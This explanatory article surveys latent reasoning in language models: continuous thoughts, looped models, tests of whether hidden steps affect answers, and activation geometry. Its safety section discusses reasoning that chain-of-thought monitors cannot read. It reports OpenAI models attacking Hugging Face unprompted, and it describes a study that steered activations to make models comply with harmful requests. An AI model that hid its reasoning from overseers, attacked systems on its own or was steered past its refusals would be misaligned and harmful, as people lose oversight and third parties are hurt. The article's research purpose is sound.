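# Measuring and steering latent reasoning through the geometry and dynamics of activations

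## What latent reasoning is and how it becomes a path in activation space

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model carries out in its activations, without writing the steps out as text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model holds at each stage of its computation. Most recent reasoning models also write a chain of thought before answering, which gives people intermediate results to read. To study reasoning that isn't written out, researchers treat each list of activations as the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. They measure the shapes that the points form and follow the path from one point to the next. They hope to detect hidden reasoning this way and, if they can, to change its course.

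### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first converts each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that many experiments on latent reasoning still use, and 5,280 in Huginn, a 2025 research model.

The vector then goes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small neural network then reworks the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that

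h(l+1) = h(l) + u(l)

where h(l) is the activation that enters layer l and u(l) is the update that the layer computes. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. (Some designs, Huginn among them, also rescale the sum after each addition.) After the last layer the model multiplies the final activation by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. That completes one forward pass. To produce text, the software picks a token, appends it to the input and runs another pass.

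A language model reduces its final activation, which contains several thousand numbers, to a single token before feeding anything back into its first layer. Later positions can still use earlier computation through attention, but at any given layer they can reach only what earlier positions had computed by that same layer. A result that first appears in a late layer can therefore return to the early layers only as a written token, which is why writing down steps is useful. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) describes a single pass as broad but shallow thinking, and a chain of thought as a way to run many passes in a row, each with the previous notes as input.

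In a toy model with two numbers per activation, each layer turns the activation (x, y) into (x + 1, y + x²), so its update is (1, x²). Starting from (1, 2), the first layer adds (1, 1) and gives (2, 3). The second layer adds (1, 4) and gives (3, 7). The trajectory is the sequence of points (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 7).

A linear probe is a classifier or regression trained to read a property from activations. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results. With weights (1, 1), the three points score 3, 5 and 10. If the probe's threshold is 8, it detects the property only after the second layer.

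A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to an activation to change what the model does. Adding (1, 0) to the starting point (1, 2) gives (2, 2). The first layer then outputs (3, 6) instead of (2, 3).

The Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in a computation's input on its output. At (1, 2) the toy layer's Jacobian has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), so a small push to x moves the new x by the same amount and the new y by about twice as much. For a push of 0.1, the Jacobian predicts a shift of (0.1, 0.2), and the true shift is (0.1, 0.21). For the steering vector above, which is a push of 1, it predicts (1, 2), and the true shift is (1, 3). The error in this example grows with the square of the push, so a measurement that is accurate near a point can badly mispredict the effect of a large intervention.

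### Unspoken steps and continuous thoughts

Researchers use the term latent reasoning for three different arrangements, and a finding about one of them need not hold for the others.

The oldest usage of "latent reasoning" concerns unmodified models. A model asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands may work out "France" in its layers and answer "Paris" in one pass, without ever writing "France". *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work in which researchers built a set of such two-hop questions and recovered the intermediate answer from the activations. It also cites evidence that a model's answer can depend on an unwritten process other than the chain of thought it writes out, so latent reasoning also occurs in models that write their steps.

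The second arrangement is the continuous thought, a final-layer activation, taken after the model's final normalisation, that goes back into the model as its next input in place of a token. Hao and colleagues introduced it in a method called Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought). A special marker after the question switches the model into latent mode, and a second marker switches it back to text. Hao and colleagues tried training a classifier to decide when to stop, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well, and they mostly used that.

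Such a model has to learn what to put in its continuous thoughts without examples of correct ones, so Coconut trains it in stages using written reasoning. For a problem with three written steps, the model first trains on the full text. In the next stage, one continuous thought replaces the first step, and the model has to predict steps two and three and the answer. Then two thoughts replace two steps, and so on until only thoughts and the answer remain. A setting c allows more than one thought per step. The training loss covers only the text that comes after the thoughts, so it trains a thought to make the rest of the solution easier to predict, not to compress the sentence it replaced. The loss can be used to adjust the thoughts because the whole chain is differentiable, which means that a small change in a thought produces a small, computable change in the loss. Training is slower because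 n thoughts require n + 1 passes, one after another.

CODI, from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, drops the stages. Shen and colleagues suspected that Coconut's curriculum causes forgetting, with an error at one stage spoiling those that follow. In their method a single network plays two parts. As teacher it learns to write the reasoning steps and the answer. As student it gets the question, produces six continuous thoughts and then answers. The training loss is a weighted sum,

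L = α·L(teacher) + β·L(student) + γ·L(distillation)

and the distillation term makes the thoughts useful. It takes the token just before the answer, the colon in "The answer is:", and measures the absolute difference between the teacher's and the student's activations there, averaged over all layers. Only the student's side moves to close the gap. Shen and colleagues reason that a written chain affects this token mainly by shifting its activation, so a student that reproduces the shift has absorbed what the chain contributed. They cut the last step from the teacher's chain, because otherwise the teacher could copy the result from there and its activation would hold little of the reasoning.

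On GSM8k, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, GPT-2 scored 43.7% with CODI, 44.1% with written steps, 34.1% with Coconut and 19.1% with no steps. The gap between CODI and written steps was wider on a Llama model with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), at 55.6% against 61.6%. These scores don't show how much the latent thoughts contribute. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) found logic tasks on which latent reasoning models hardly need them.

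Coconut feeds the final activation back unchanged, while CODI first passes it through a two-layer network and a normalisation step. Each CODI thought therefore has two versions, the vector that leaves the top of the model and the vector that enters at the bottom. The path through the output vectors can have a different shape from the path through the input vectors.

### Looped models

A looped model applies the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. It needs no special thought positions, and the extra computation happens inside what would otherwise be a single pass. Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens, has three parts. A prelude P of two layers turns the input tokens x into an embedded input e. A block R of four layers then runs r times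 on a state s, which starts as random noise. A coda C of two layers turns the final state into next-token probabilities p:

e = P(x);  s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)) for i = 1, …, r;  p = C(s(r))

The model stores eight layers. With 32 loops it runs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132.

The embedded input e enters the block again at every loop, which researchers call input injection. Geiping and colleagues justify it by comparison with gradient descent, which improves a guess step by step against some data. Each step has to use the data, or the outcome depends only on the starting guess. In Huginn, the block joins e and the current state end to end, and a learned matrix shrinks the result to the normal width. Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops at random during training, with a mean of about 32, so that the model would work at many depths. To save memory, they sent the training signal back through only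 the last eight loops.

Ouro, the model in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), loops its entire stack of layers, normally four times. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) points out that Ouro has no prelude and no input injection, so the question enters only once, as the starting state. After each loop, a small exit gate estimates the probability that the model should stop there if it hasn't stopped already. Suppose the gate gives 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second. The cumulative probability of having stopped is 0.2 after the first loop and 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 after the second, so with a threshold of 0.5 the model stops after two loops. Under ordinary training, the gate drifts towards always using the maximum number of loops, because late loops get more training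 signal, improve, and so get still more. Zhu and colleagues counter this with a loss term that rewards a spread of exit points.

They report that Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. In controlled tests, looping did not help a model store more facts per parameter, but it did improve the model's ability to combine facts, roughly as one would expect if loops perform reasoning steps. This comparison with ordinary models favors looped models, though. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Loop the Loopies!* that running a model four times per token also takes about four times the training compute, so the larger Ouro should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10 billion parameters, and Huginn with one of 112 billion. Their own Loopie models, the larger with 20 billion parameters, loop only twice and repeat each layer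 immediately (layer 1, layer 1, layer 2, layer 2), whereas Ouro runs the full stack before starting over.

### Four meanings of time

Activations must be ordered to form a path, and these architectures allow four ways of ordering them. *The Latent Space*, a survey of the field by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), uses one of these, token order, when it describes a token sequence as mapping to a trajectory in latent space.

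| Axis | One step along the path | Where it exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | From the activation after one layer to the activation after the next, at one position | Every transformer |
| Tokens | From one text position to the next, at one layer | Every transformer |
| Loops | From the state after one run of the repeated block to the state after the next run | Huginn, Ouro, Loopie |
| Continuous thoughts | From one fed-back vector to the next | Coconut, CODI |

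A claim that a trajectory is long, smooth or sharply bent can't be interpreted unless we know the axis along which the states were recorded. For one token position in Huginn run for 32 loops, recording the state once per loop gives 32 points, while recording it after every layer, including the prelude and coda, gives 132. The computation is the same, but the two curves can differ in length, speed and curvature. In Loopie, each loop repeats a single layer, so successive loops are not complete passes through the stack that can be compared with each other.

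Whether an activation has settled can depend on whether we compare it across loops or across layers. Blayney and colleagues made both comparisons in four looped models. In three of them, the activation after any given layer soon stops changing from one loop to the next, but within each loop the activation keeps moving from layer to layer around the same closed path.

### Directions, curved surfaces and dynamics

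Attempts to learn from such paths rely on two ideas. The first concerns what a location in activation space means. Its common form, the linear representation hypothesis, holds that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that the concept's strength is how far an activation extends in that direction. The direction is seldom a coordinate axis, and Yu and colleagues note that single dimensions don't correspond straightforwardly to features that people can interpret. If the hypothesis is right, a linear probe can read a concept along its direction, and a steering vector can strengthen or weaken the concept by adding or subtracting that direction. But a direction that a probe can read may not work for steering, because the probe may find a property that later layers never use. Pushing activations along that direction then changes nothing of interest.

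Some concepts may not fit on a line. For example, a model might store the seasons around a circle, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The vector from spring to summer is (−1, 1). Adding it to summer gives (−1, 2), which is well outside the circle and far from autumn. The circle is a manifold, a curved surface of lower dimension near which the natural activations lie. The point (−1, 2) is off-manifold, and the later layers were not trained to process it. Whether real models store a given concept along a line or a curve is an empirical question, and the answer determines whether a fixed steering vector can work.

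The other idea is about movement. A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that turns each state into the next, and mathematicians have many tools for testing whether such a system settles down, cycles, or moves nearby starting points apart. Neuroscientists applied these tools to recurrent neural networks, which repeatedly update a single state. They trained a network on a task such as weighing noisy evidence, searched for states that the update barely changes, and used the Jacobian at those states to explain how the network held a memory or reached a decision.

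Looped models fit this description almost literally. Blayney and colleagues write the update for some of them as

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·e + a nonlinear remainder

where x is the state, e the injected input, t the loop, and A and B are matrices. The rule is the same at every loop. Strictly, though, the state is the whole table of activations for all positions in the text, because attention links them, and the path at a single position is only one slice of it.

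The other axes fit less well. Along the layers of an ordinary model, the rule changes at every step because each layer has its own parameters. Along tokens, each step adds an outside input, the token that the software has just chosen. Continuous thoughts are an intermediate case. The same network produces each one, but it can attend to everything earlier in the sequence, so the latest thought alone does not determine the next. Terms from the study of recurrent networks, such as "attractor", can safely be used for Huginn's loops, but using them elsewhere needs an argument.

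### Why it matters that no one can read it

Much of the interest in these paths comes from AI safety. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that models which reason in human language give people, or other software, an unusual opportunity to check the written reasoning for an intent to misbehave. They called the method imperfect and possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, recalls that OpenAI credited the method with exposing misaligned behaviour while a model was still in training. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, that reading the models' chains of thought was one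 of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened. A continuous thought or a looped state can't be read this way, so someone has to decode it and then show that the decoding is right.

Models also get better at unspoken reasoning without any change in architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps as their perplexity falls, meaning they get better at predicting text. It reports the same effect from some architectural changes. The OpenAI researchers call their measures imperfect proxies, but still conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous researcher draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all leading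 laboratories to publish their figures.

How far the leading models have gone beyond this is only partly public. Until recently, frontier models wrote out their reasoning in English, in what Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*, calls a scratchpad. At the start of September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with recurrent depth, another name for looping. According to Kahn, the loops cover only part of the architecture. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4" and promised more detail later. By Hashim's account, he did not deny the loops. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, observes that Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 appeal to developers.

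Pachocki's figure suggests that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, and Hashim reads it the same way. A more exact estimate is hard to derive from the figure because OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 did not give the number of layers. A week after the first report, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still treated the architecture as rumour, and on 5 December draganover wrote only that Astra is "reportedly" a looped transformer. The number of loops, the layers they cover and whether Astra uses input injection are not public. The reports concern loops and are not evidence that Astra uses continuous thoughts as Coconut does. Several experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since competitors could copy the technique and take it further.

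Recording activations requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers study open models, which are far smaller than closed ones. Studies of continuous thoughts have used GPT-2 and one-billion-parameter Llama models, and *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Studies of looped models have usually used Huginn and Ouro, which have 3.5 billion parameters or fewer.

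## Checking that the hidden steps affect the answer

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a language model to play chess with four continuous thoughts before each move. On any one board, the four vectors point in clearly different directions, so they form a path whose length and bends can be measured. But the path is nearly the same on every board, and replacing all four thoughts with one fixed vector leaves the share of legal moves unchanged. Measuring the path would therefore show nothing about how the model picks a move.

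Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore recommend verifying that a model needs its continuous thoughts on a given task before studying how it uses them. Several tests can establish whether it needs them, and some are easy to misread.

### Ending the reasoning early

The simplest test is to insert the marker that ends latent reasoning earlier than usual, which forces the model to answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied it to Coconut and CODI models that they built on GPT-2 Small and a one-billion-parameter Llama, all with six continuous thoughts, which they call latent tokens. They used three datasets. GSM8k-Aug is an enlarged version of GSM8k in which each problem comes with a worked solution of one to eight equations. PrOntoQA and ProsQA are logic puzzles about invented categories. A ProsQA puzzle lists facts such as "Every bompus is a wumpus" and asks which of two categories Tom belongs to. The solution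 chains three to six facts, and many of the other facts don't lead to the answer. PrOntoQA puzzles take six steps and contain fewer of these distracting facts.

For each problem, researchers cut the reasoning off after zero to five thoughts and compared the answer with the one the model gave after all six. On the logic puzzles, the latent-reasoning models needed on average between 0% and 4% of their thoughts before the answer stopped changing, which means they needed none in nearly every case. Models that wrote their steps out needed 47% to 98% of them. On arithmetic, by contrast, Coconut needed 69% of its thoughts with GPT-2 and 23% with Llama, while CODI needed 54% and 38%.

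On the logic puzzles, the model's confidence barely changed even when it had more thoughts, just as its answer did not change. The probability of the final answer stayed near 1 throughout. On arithmetic, that probability rose with each added thought.

### Giving every method the same training

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 scored 98.0% on ProsQA with Coconut, 76.0% when trained to answer directly and 74.2% with written steps. That gap is odd if Coconut's thoughts do nothing on ProsQA, but the comparison isn't fair. The direct-answer model never saw the worked solutions that Coconut learned from, and the Coconut model made 50 passes over the training data, against 25 for the other two.

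To remove these differences they trained single models that can answer in three modes, following a method from a December 2025 LessWrong post by Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues. The loss adds together the errors on direct answers, written steps and continuous thoughts, and markers after the question select the mode. All modes share the same parameters and data, so a gap between them has to come from what happens between question and answer. Accuracy, in percent:

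| Model | ProsQA, direct | ProsQA, thoughts | ProsQA, written | GSM8k-Aug, direct | GSM8k-Aug, thoughts | GSM8k-Aug, written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 88.2 | 22.4 | 22.1 | 41.3 |
| Coconut, Llama | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 59.4 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.2 |
| CODI, Llama | 96.8 | 96.4 | 94.8 | 36.1 | 33.7 | 53.6 |

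Latent reasoning's advantage over direct answers almost disappears on ProsQA, and the two modes never differ by more than 0.3 points on PrOntoQA, so the gain came from the training.

In the arithmetic columns, continuous thoughts clearly beat direct answers in only one of the four models, CODI on GPT-2. For CODI on Llama, Cywiński and colleagues found a gain of 4.9 points, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a loss of 2.4. Both results are far below the 24.7-point gain that Shen and colleagues had reported for separately trained models. This doesn't contradict the early-stopping result. Early stopping tests whether a finished model depends on its thoughts, while matched training tests whether the thoughts add anything that the model couldn't have learned to do without them. A model trained to answer directly can do without thoughts that another model needs. Geometric analysis requires only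 that a model depends on its thoughts, so the case for studying arithmetic rests on the separately trained models.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) uses a narrower control. It keeps Coconut's thought positions and curriculum but fills the positions with learned vectors, so no activation feeds back. Any pattern that still appears without the feedback can't be evidence that the feedback caused it.

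### The dispute over breadth-first search

These results bear on the best-known claim about continuous thoughts, that they allow breadth-first search, in which a solver follows all the possible next steps in parallel and drops the bad ones later. Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA to require planning, and they attributed Coconut's high score on it to this kind of search. They argued that a model has to choose one category when it writes a step but can represent several in a continuous thought.

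Part of their evidence was that accuracy rose and invented facts became rarer as they raised the number of thoughts from zero to six. But after the thoughts, the model still had to write out the remaining steps in words. With zero thoughts it wrote the whole solution, which GPT-2 does badly on this task, and with six it wrote little besides the answer. More thoughts therefore meant less writing, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Dilgren and Wiegreffe expect that the thoughts would have proved unnecessary if the model had been forced to answer immediately.

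The other evidence for search came from vocabulary projection. The first thought spread its probability over several categories, and the second concentrated it. Hao and colleagues did not report which category had the highest probability. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that it is the model's final answer, although in a search it should have been the next step. *BDH-CQ* (2026) also points out that the Coconut paper's own control experiments, which varied the curriculum, reproduce much of the result on logic tasks.

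Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found that something like the search does occur under some conditions. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, using Coconut's curriculum. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy on ProsQA by at most one percentage point, and the final answer dominated the projections from the first step. They then trained small transformers from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. In these models, the intermediate thoughts gave the correct next category more probability than its neighbours, but the neighbours still had substantial probability. Removing the thoughts from a two-layer model cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%.

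That contrast has more than one possible cause. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining teaches a model to commit to a single token in its last layers, which would destroy any mixture of candidates. But their small models also had an easier task and a different curriculum, which trained i thoughts to predict the i-th category on the path. Width also mattered among networks of about 15 million parameters. Without its thoughts, a two-layer network with 768 numbers per activation fell from 96.0% to 30.9%, but a 12-layer network with 320 numbers fell only from 72.4% to 70.0%, so training from scratch is evidently not enough by itself to make a model depend on its thoughts.

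The claim that latent thoughts carry out a breadth-first search might still hold for arithmetic, where the thoughts have some effect on the answer. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports an attempt to test this on GSM8k, but Coconut's reasoning pattern collapsed during inference, and the researchers had to change the training before they could look for a search. So far, breadth-first search has been shown to be possible in small, purpose-built networks, but it is a poor description of the fine-tuned models that prompted the idea.

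### Removing or replacing thoughts

Early stopping treats the hidden steps as a block. To find out which ones matter, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* sets one of the six to zero, recomputes everything after it and counts how often the final answer changes from right to wrong or the reverse. The paper runs this test on Coconut and CODI, each with three base models of up to four billion parameters. On GSM8k, several models changed 10% to 20% of their answers or more. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the rate mostly stayed below 10%. Some steps mattered more than others, often those in the middle. Coconut generally changed more answers than CODI on the same base model, and stronger base models changed fewer.

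Even if disturbing a single step rarely changes the answer, the thoughts may still affect it, since a neighbouring step may carry the same information. The study also traced how each disturbance affected later steps by reading out the correct answer's probabilities there. With written reasoning, at least 60% of the influence passed between neighbouring steps. With continuous thoughts, much more of the influence skipped steps, and in Coconut early steps often directly affected the last one. Adjacent points on a latent path may therefore not be consecutive steps of an argument.

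The study acknowledges a more basic weakness of zeroing. A vector of zeros may be off-manifold, meaning unlike the vectors the model normally processes, so the answer may change because the input is strange, regardless of what information the thought held. To check for this, the researchers repeated the test on one CODI model with five other replacements, including average thoughts and added noise, and the same steps stood out. Kshirsagar's chess experiment shows how badly zeroing can mislead without such a check.

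Kshirsagar fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 12,002 chess positions with written analyses in five sections. Four continuous thoughts then took the place of the first two sections, and reinforcement learning followed, with a reward that required a legal move before it counted the move's quality. The table gives the percentage of legal moves under six conditions. (The last column repeats the test on ten times as many positions.)

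| What fills the four thought positions | Before reinforcement learning, 100 positions | After, 100 positions | After, 1,000 positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| One fixed average thought | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Random vectors of the same magnitude | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

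Replacing the thoughts with random vectors does no measurable harm, so the model isn't using what the thoughts contain. Replacing them with zeros breaks the output, and on the larger sample only 19% of the responses still had the required format. Testing only zeros would therefore have wrongly suggested that the thoughts are vital. Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning improved the weights and made the model more robust to disruption, but didn't teach it to use its thoughts.

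The result comes from a single training run, and the model could also have reasoned in the remaining three sections of analysis, which it still wrote after its thoughts. It matched the top choice of the chess engine Stockfish on only 9% to 10% of positions at every stage of training, so there may have been little chess reasoning for the thoughts to contain.

*CALR* (2026) reports the same pattern in RoT, a visual latent reasoner. Deleting or randomising its latent vectors cut accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, but replacing them with vectors from a different problem only lowered it to 0.42. RoT therefore needs latent vectors from some problem in those positions, but which problem they come from hardly affects accuracy.

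Replacing thoughts with others of the same kind is thus the more informative test. Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each thought with the average thought at its position, which removes problem-specific information. Accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by at most 0.2 points. On arithmetic, it fell by 26.0 points for Coconut and 31.5 for CODI with GPT-2, and by 5.8 and 25.0 points, respectively, with Llama. This is the best evidence that arithmetic thoughts carry information about the problem.

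*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) tests how much the hidden steps affect the answer, using pairs of questions that differ in one number and so have different answers. It gives the model one question with the reasoning for the other, and measures how often the answer follows that reasoning. This happens in 97% of pairs with written reasoning, compared with 32% for CODI's hidden steps and 7% for Coconut's. The rates for hidden steps may be lower partly because those steps were often already wrong on the harder questions.

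### Larger models and misleading data

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied Coconut to four models with seven or eight billion parameters (two Llamas, a Qwen and a Falcon), each with five continuous thoughts. In one experiment, they swapped thoughts between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 3 scored 60.9% before the swap and 61.0% after it, although 17.9% of its answers changed. When they swapped written reasoning instead, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. With Coconut, Falcon's accuracy fell the most, from 74.4% to 71.0%.

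They also trained linear probes to recognise a property, such as whether an instruction is harmful, and then pushed activations just far enough to lower the probe's score, aiming to make the model comply with harmful requests. Pushing activations during written reasoning worked in 50% of cases with Llama 3 and 58% with Llama 2, while pushing them during continuous thoughts worked in 5% and 0%. With Qwen, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.9% and 9.6%. Qwen showed a clearer difference on a test that tried to give its answers a happier personality. Pushing activations during written reasoning raised the success rate from 8% to 94%, while pushing them during continuous thoughts raised it from 7.5% to 9.5%.

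Zhang and colleagues call the thoughts placeholders, but their models had learned latent reasoning on PrOntoQA, one of the puzzles that smaller models solve without any thoughts. After that training, there is little reason to expect the models to rely on their thoughts for general knowledge. The experiments don't show what would happen after training on arithmetic.

In a second set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. They made option C correct in about 75% of MMLU training questions and then tested Llama 3 on a balanced set. About 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after normal training. For HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, they added passages that hinted at the right answer without stating it. The model trained on these passages scored close to 100% when the test passage favoured the right answer, 13% with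 no passage and almost 0% when the passage favoured a wrong answer. A Coconut model trained without the hints scored slightly above 60% in all three cases.

A test like this shows that a model can reach high accuracy without the intended reasoning, which is a good reason to change the data before interpreting a path. It doesn't establish that continuous thoughts cause the problem, because the experiment included no model trained on the same biased data with written steps throughout. Reliance on the HotpotQA hints did jump after the first epoch, when continuous thoughts were introduced, but by then the model had also trained longer on the biased data.

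### Task or size?

The studies agree that fine-tuned models up to 1.7 billion parameters solve logic puzzles without their thoughts, and that thoughts matter less for general knowledge and common sense than for arithmetic. Whether larger models use their thoughts for arithmetic is less clear, because task and size changed together. The clear positive results come from GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama, while the studies at 7 to 14 billion parameters used general knowledge and chess. Sensitivity seems to shrink with size, both in the zeroing experiments and in the fall from 26.0 to 5.8 points for Coconut, perhaps because a stronger model gets further with the problem while it reads the question.

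One result from a larger model suggests that the hidden steps do affect the answer. Kshirsagar discusses Switch, an eight-billion-parameter latent reasoner for mathematics. Replacing its latent vectors with random ones of the right magnitude lowered its score by 9.5 points, skipping the latent step lowered it by 19.0, and using zeros lowered it by 66.7. Switch's developers took this as proof that the step contributes to the answer, while Kshirsagar saw a similar ordering in chess and concluded the opposite. The two results conflict less than these conclusions suggest, because random vectors did not measurably lower the chess model's score. But the Switch test used only problems that the model had already solved, so the changes could lower its score but never raise it.

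How much the answer depends on the hidden steps may also change during training. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) argues for tracking this dependence across checkpoints. A result for one version of a model shouldn't be assumed to hold for another.

### When to go on to the geometry

Replacing each problem's latent thoughts with those from another problem, or with the average thought for each position, tests whether the thoughts affect the answer. The test should use the same checkpoint and task as the planned measurements. If accuracy drops well beyond normal variation while the output stays well formed, the path through the thoughts is worth analysing, especially on the problems whose answers changed. The case for analysing it is stronger if the new answers fit the thoughts taken from the other problems.

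If accuracy holds, the analysis of the continuous thoughts can end there, even if zeroing or deleting them ruins accuracy. The model needs those positions filled but doesn't use what differs between one problem's thoughts and another's. This rules out only reasoning through the continuous thoughts. The model may still have reasoned across its layers while reading the question, which needs a separate test.

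## Recording activations and mapping their shape

Once a replacement test has shown that hidden steps affect the answer, researchers can start to measure those steps. Even a short text produces thousands of activations, so researchers choose which layer and position to study. They also decide whether to average, centre and rescale the vectors, and how to measure the distance between them. Changing any of these choices can change the shape they find for the same computation.

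### Layer, position and averaging

In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried to identify types of reasoning step, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic, from activations. Middle-layer activations worked best in all three models. Researchers often find such layers by scanning every layer for the one that separates labelled examples most clearly, but with dozens of layers, one may separate them well by chance. *StateSwap* (2026), which uses multiple-choice questions, checks for this by shuffling the labels ten times and repeating the scan. Separation peaked clearly in the intermediate layers with the true labels and was poor in every layer with the shuffled ones.

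The token position at which activations are recorded matters because the model predicts different things at neighbouring tokens. In a list such as "533,460,689", it has to predict a number at each comma and a comma at each number. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave lists like this one to Llama 3.2 and mostly analysed the activations at the commas. For written reasoning, Jeong and colleagues mainly used the middle token of each step, while Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, used the last.

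Averaging activations over all the tokens in a step reduces noise, but the average can land where no activation lies. In the earlier example of seasons stored around a circle, spring and autumn average to the centre, which represents no season. Averaging also discards the order of the tokens, so it can't show how activations move within the step.

### What counts as near

Activations in one layer often share a large common component, which researchers remove by subtracting the mean (centring). Centring can reverse the result of a comparison. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9998. Subtracting their mean, (100, 0), gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

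The table lists five ways to measure how far apart two activations a and b are, with d = a − b.

| Measure | Distance | a and b are near if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean | √(dᵀd) | their coordinates differ little |
| Cosine | 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them | they point the same way, whatever their lengths |
| Whitened | √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations | they differ little compared with the usual spread in that direction |
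| Output scores | √(dᵀWᵀWd), where W is the output matrix | W gives every token in the vocabulary a similar score for both |
| Output probabilities | √(dᵀJᵀHJd), for small d | switching from one to the other barely changes the next-token probabilities |

Suppose a centred set of activations has a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The point (10, 0) is 10 units from the origin in Euclidean distance, and (0, 3) is 3 units away. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, here 10 and 1, so the points become (1, 0) and (0, 3). The second point is now farther from the origin because it lies three standard deviations from the mean, while the first lies only one.

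The coordinates of real activations are correlated, so whitening has to rescale along the principal axes of the cloud, which researchers estimate from the covariance matrix. Whitening inflates directions in which activations hardly vary, and these may contain only noise. Cosine similarity doesn't rescale the axes, and it ignores length. This is useful when lengths vary for irrelevant reasons, but it means cosine similarity can't distinguish (10, 0) from (1, 0).

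None of these three measures takes account of what the model does with an activation. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, object that a few outlier coordinates can dominate raw distance without contributing to predictions. They use the metric G = WᵀW, following Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference*. A difference d between two final activations changes the token scores by Wd, and its length under G is exactly the length of that change. (Jiang and colleagues call the conversion "semantic whitening", but it doesn't equalise variances.)

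Movement under this metric does not always change the model's probabilities, although Jiang and colleagues write that it reflects a genuine shift in them. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and let W have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). A step of 1 along the x-axis raises both scores by 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the difference between scores. A step of 1 along the y-axis raises one score and lowers the other, which changes the probabilities. Under G both steps have the same length, √2. Using G below the final layer raises another problem, because later layers transform the activation before W is applied. Manson nonetheless used G across all layers of two small models.

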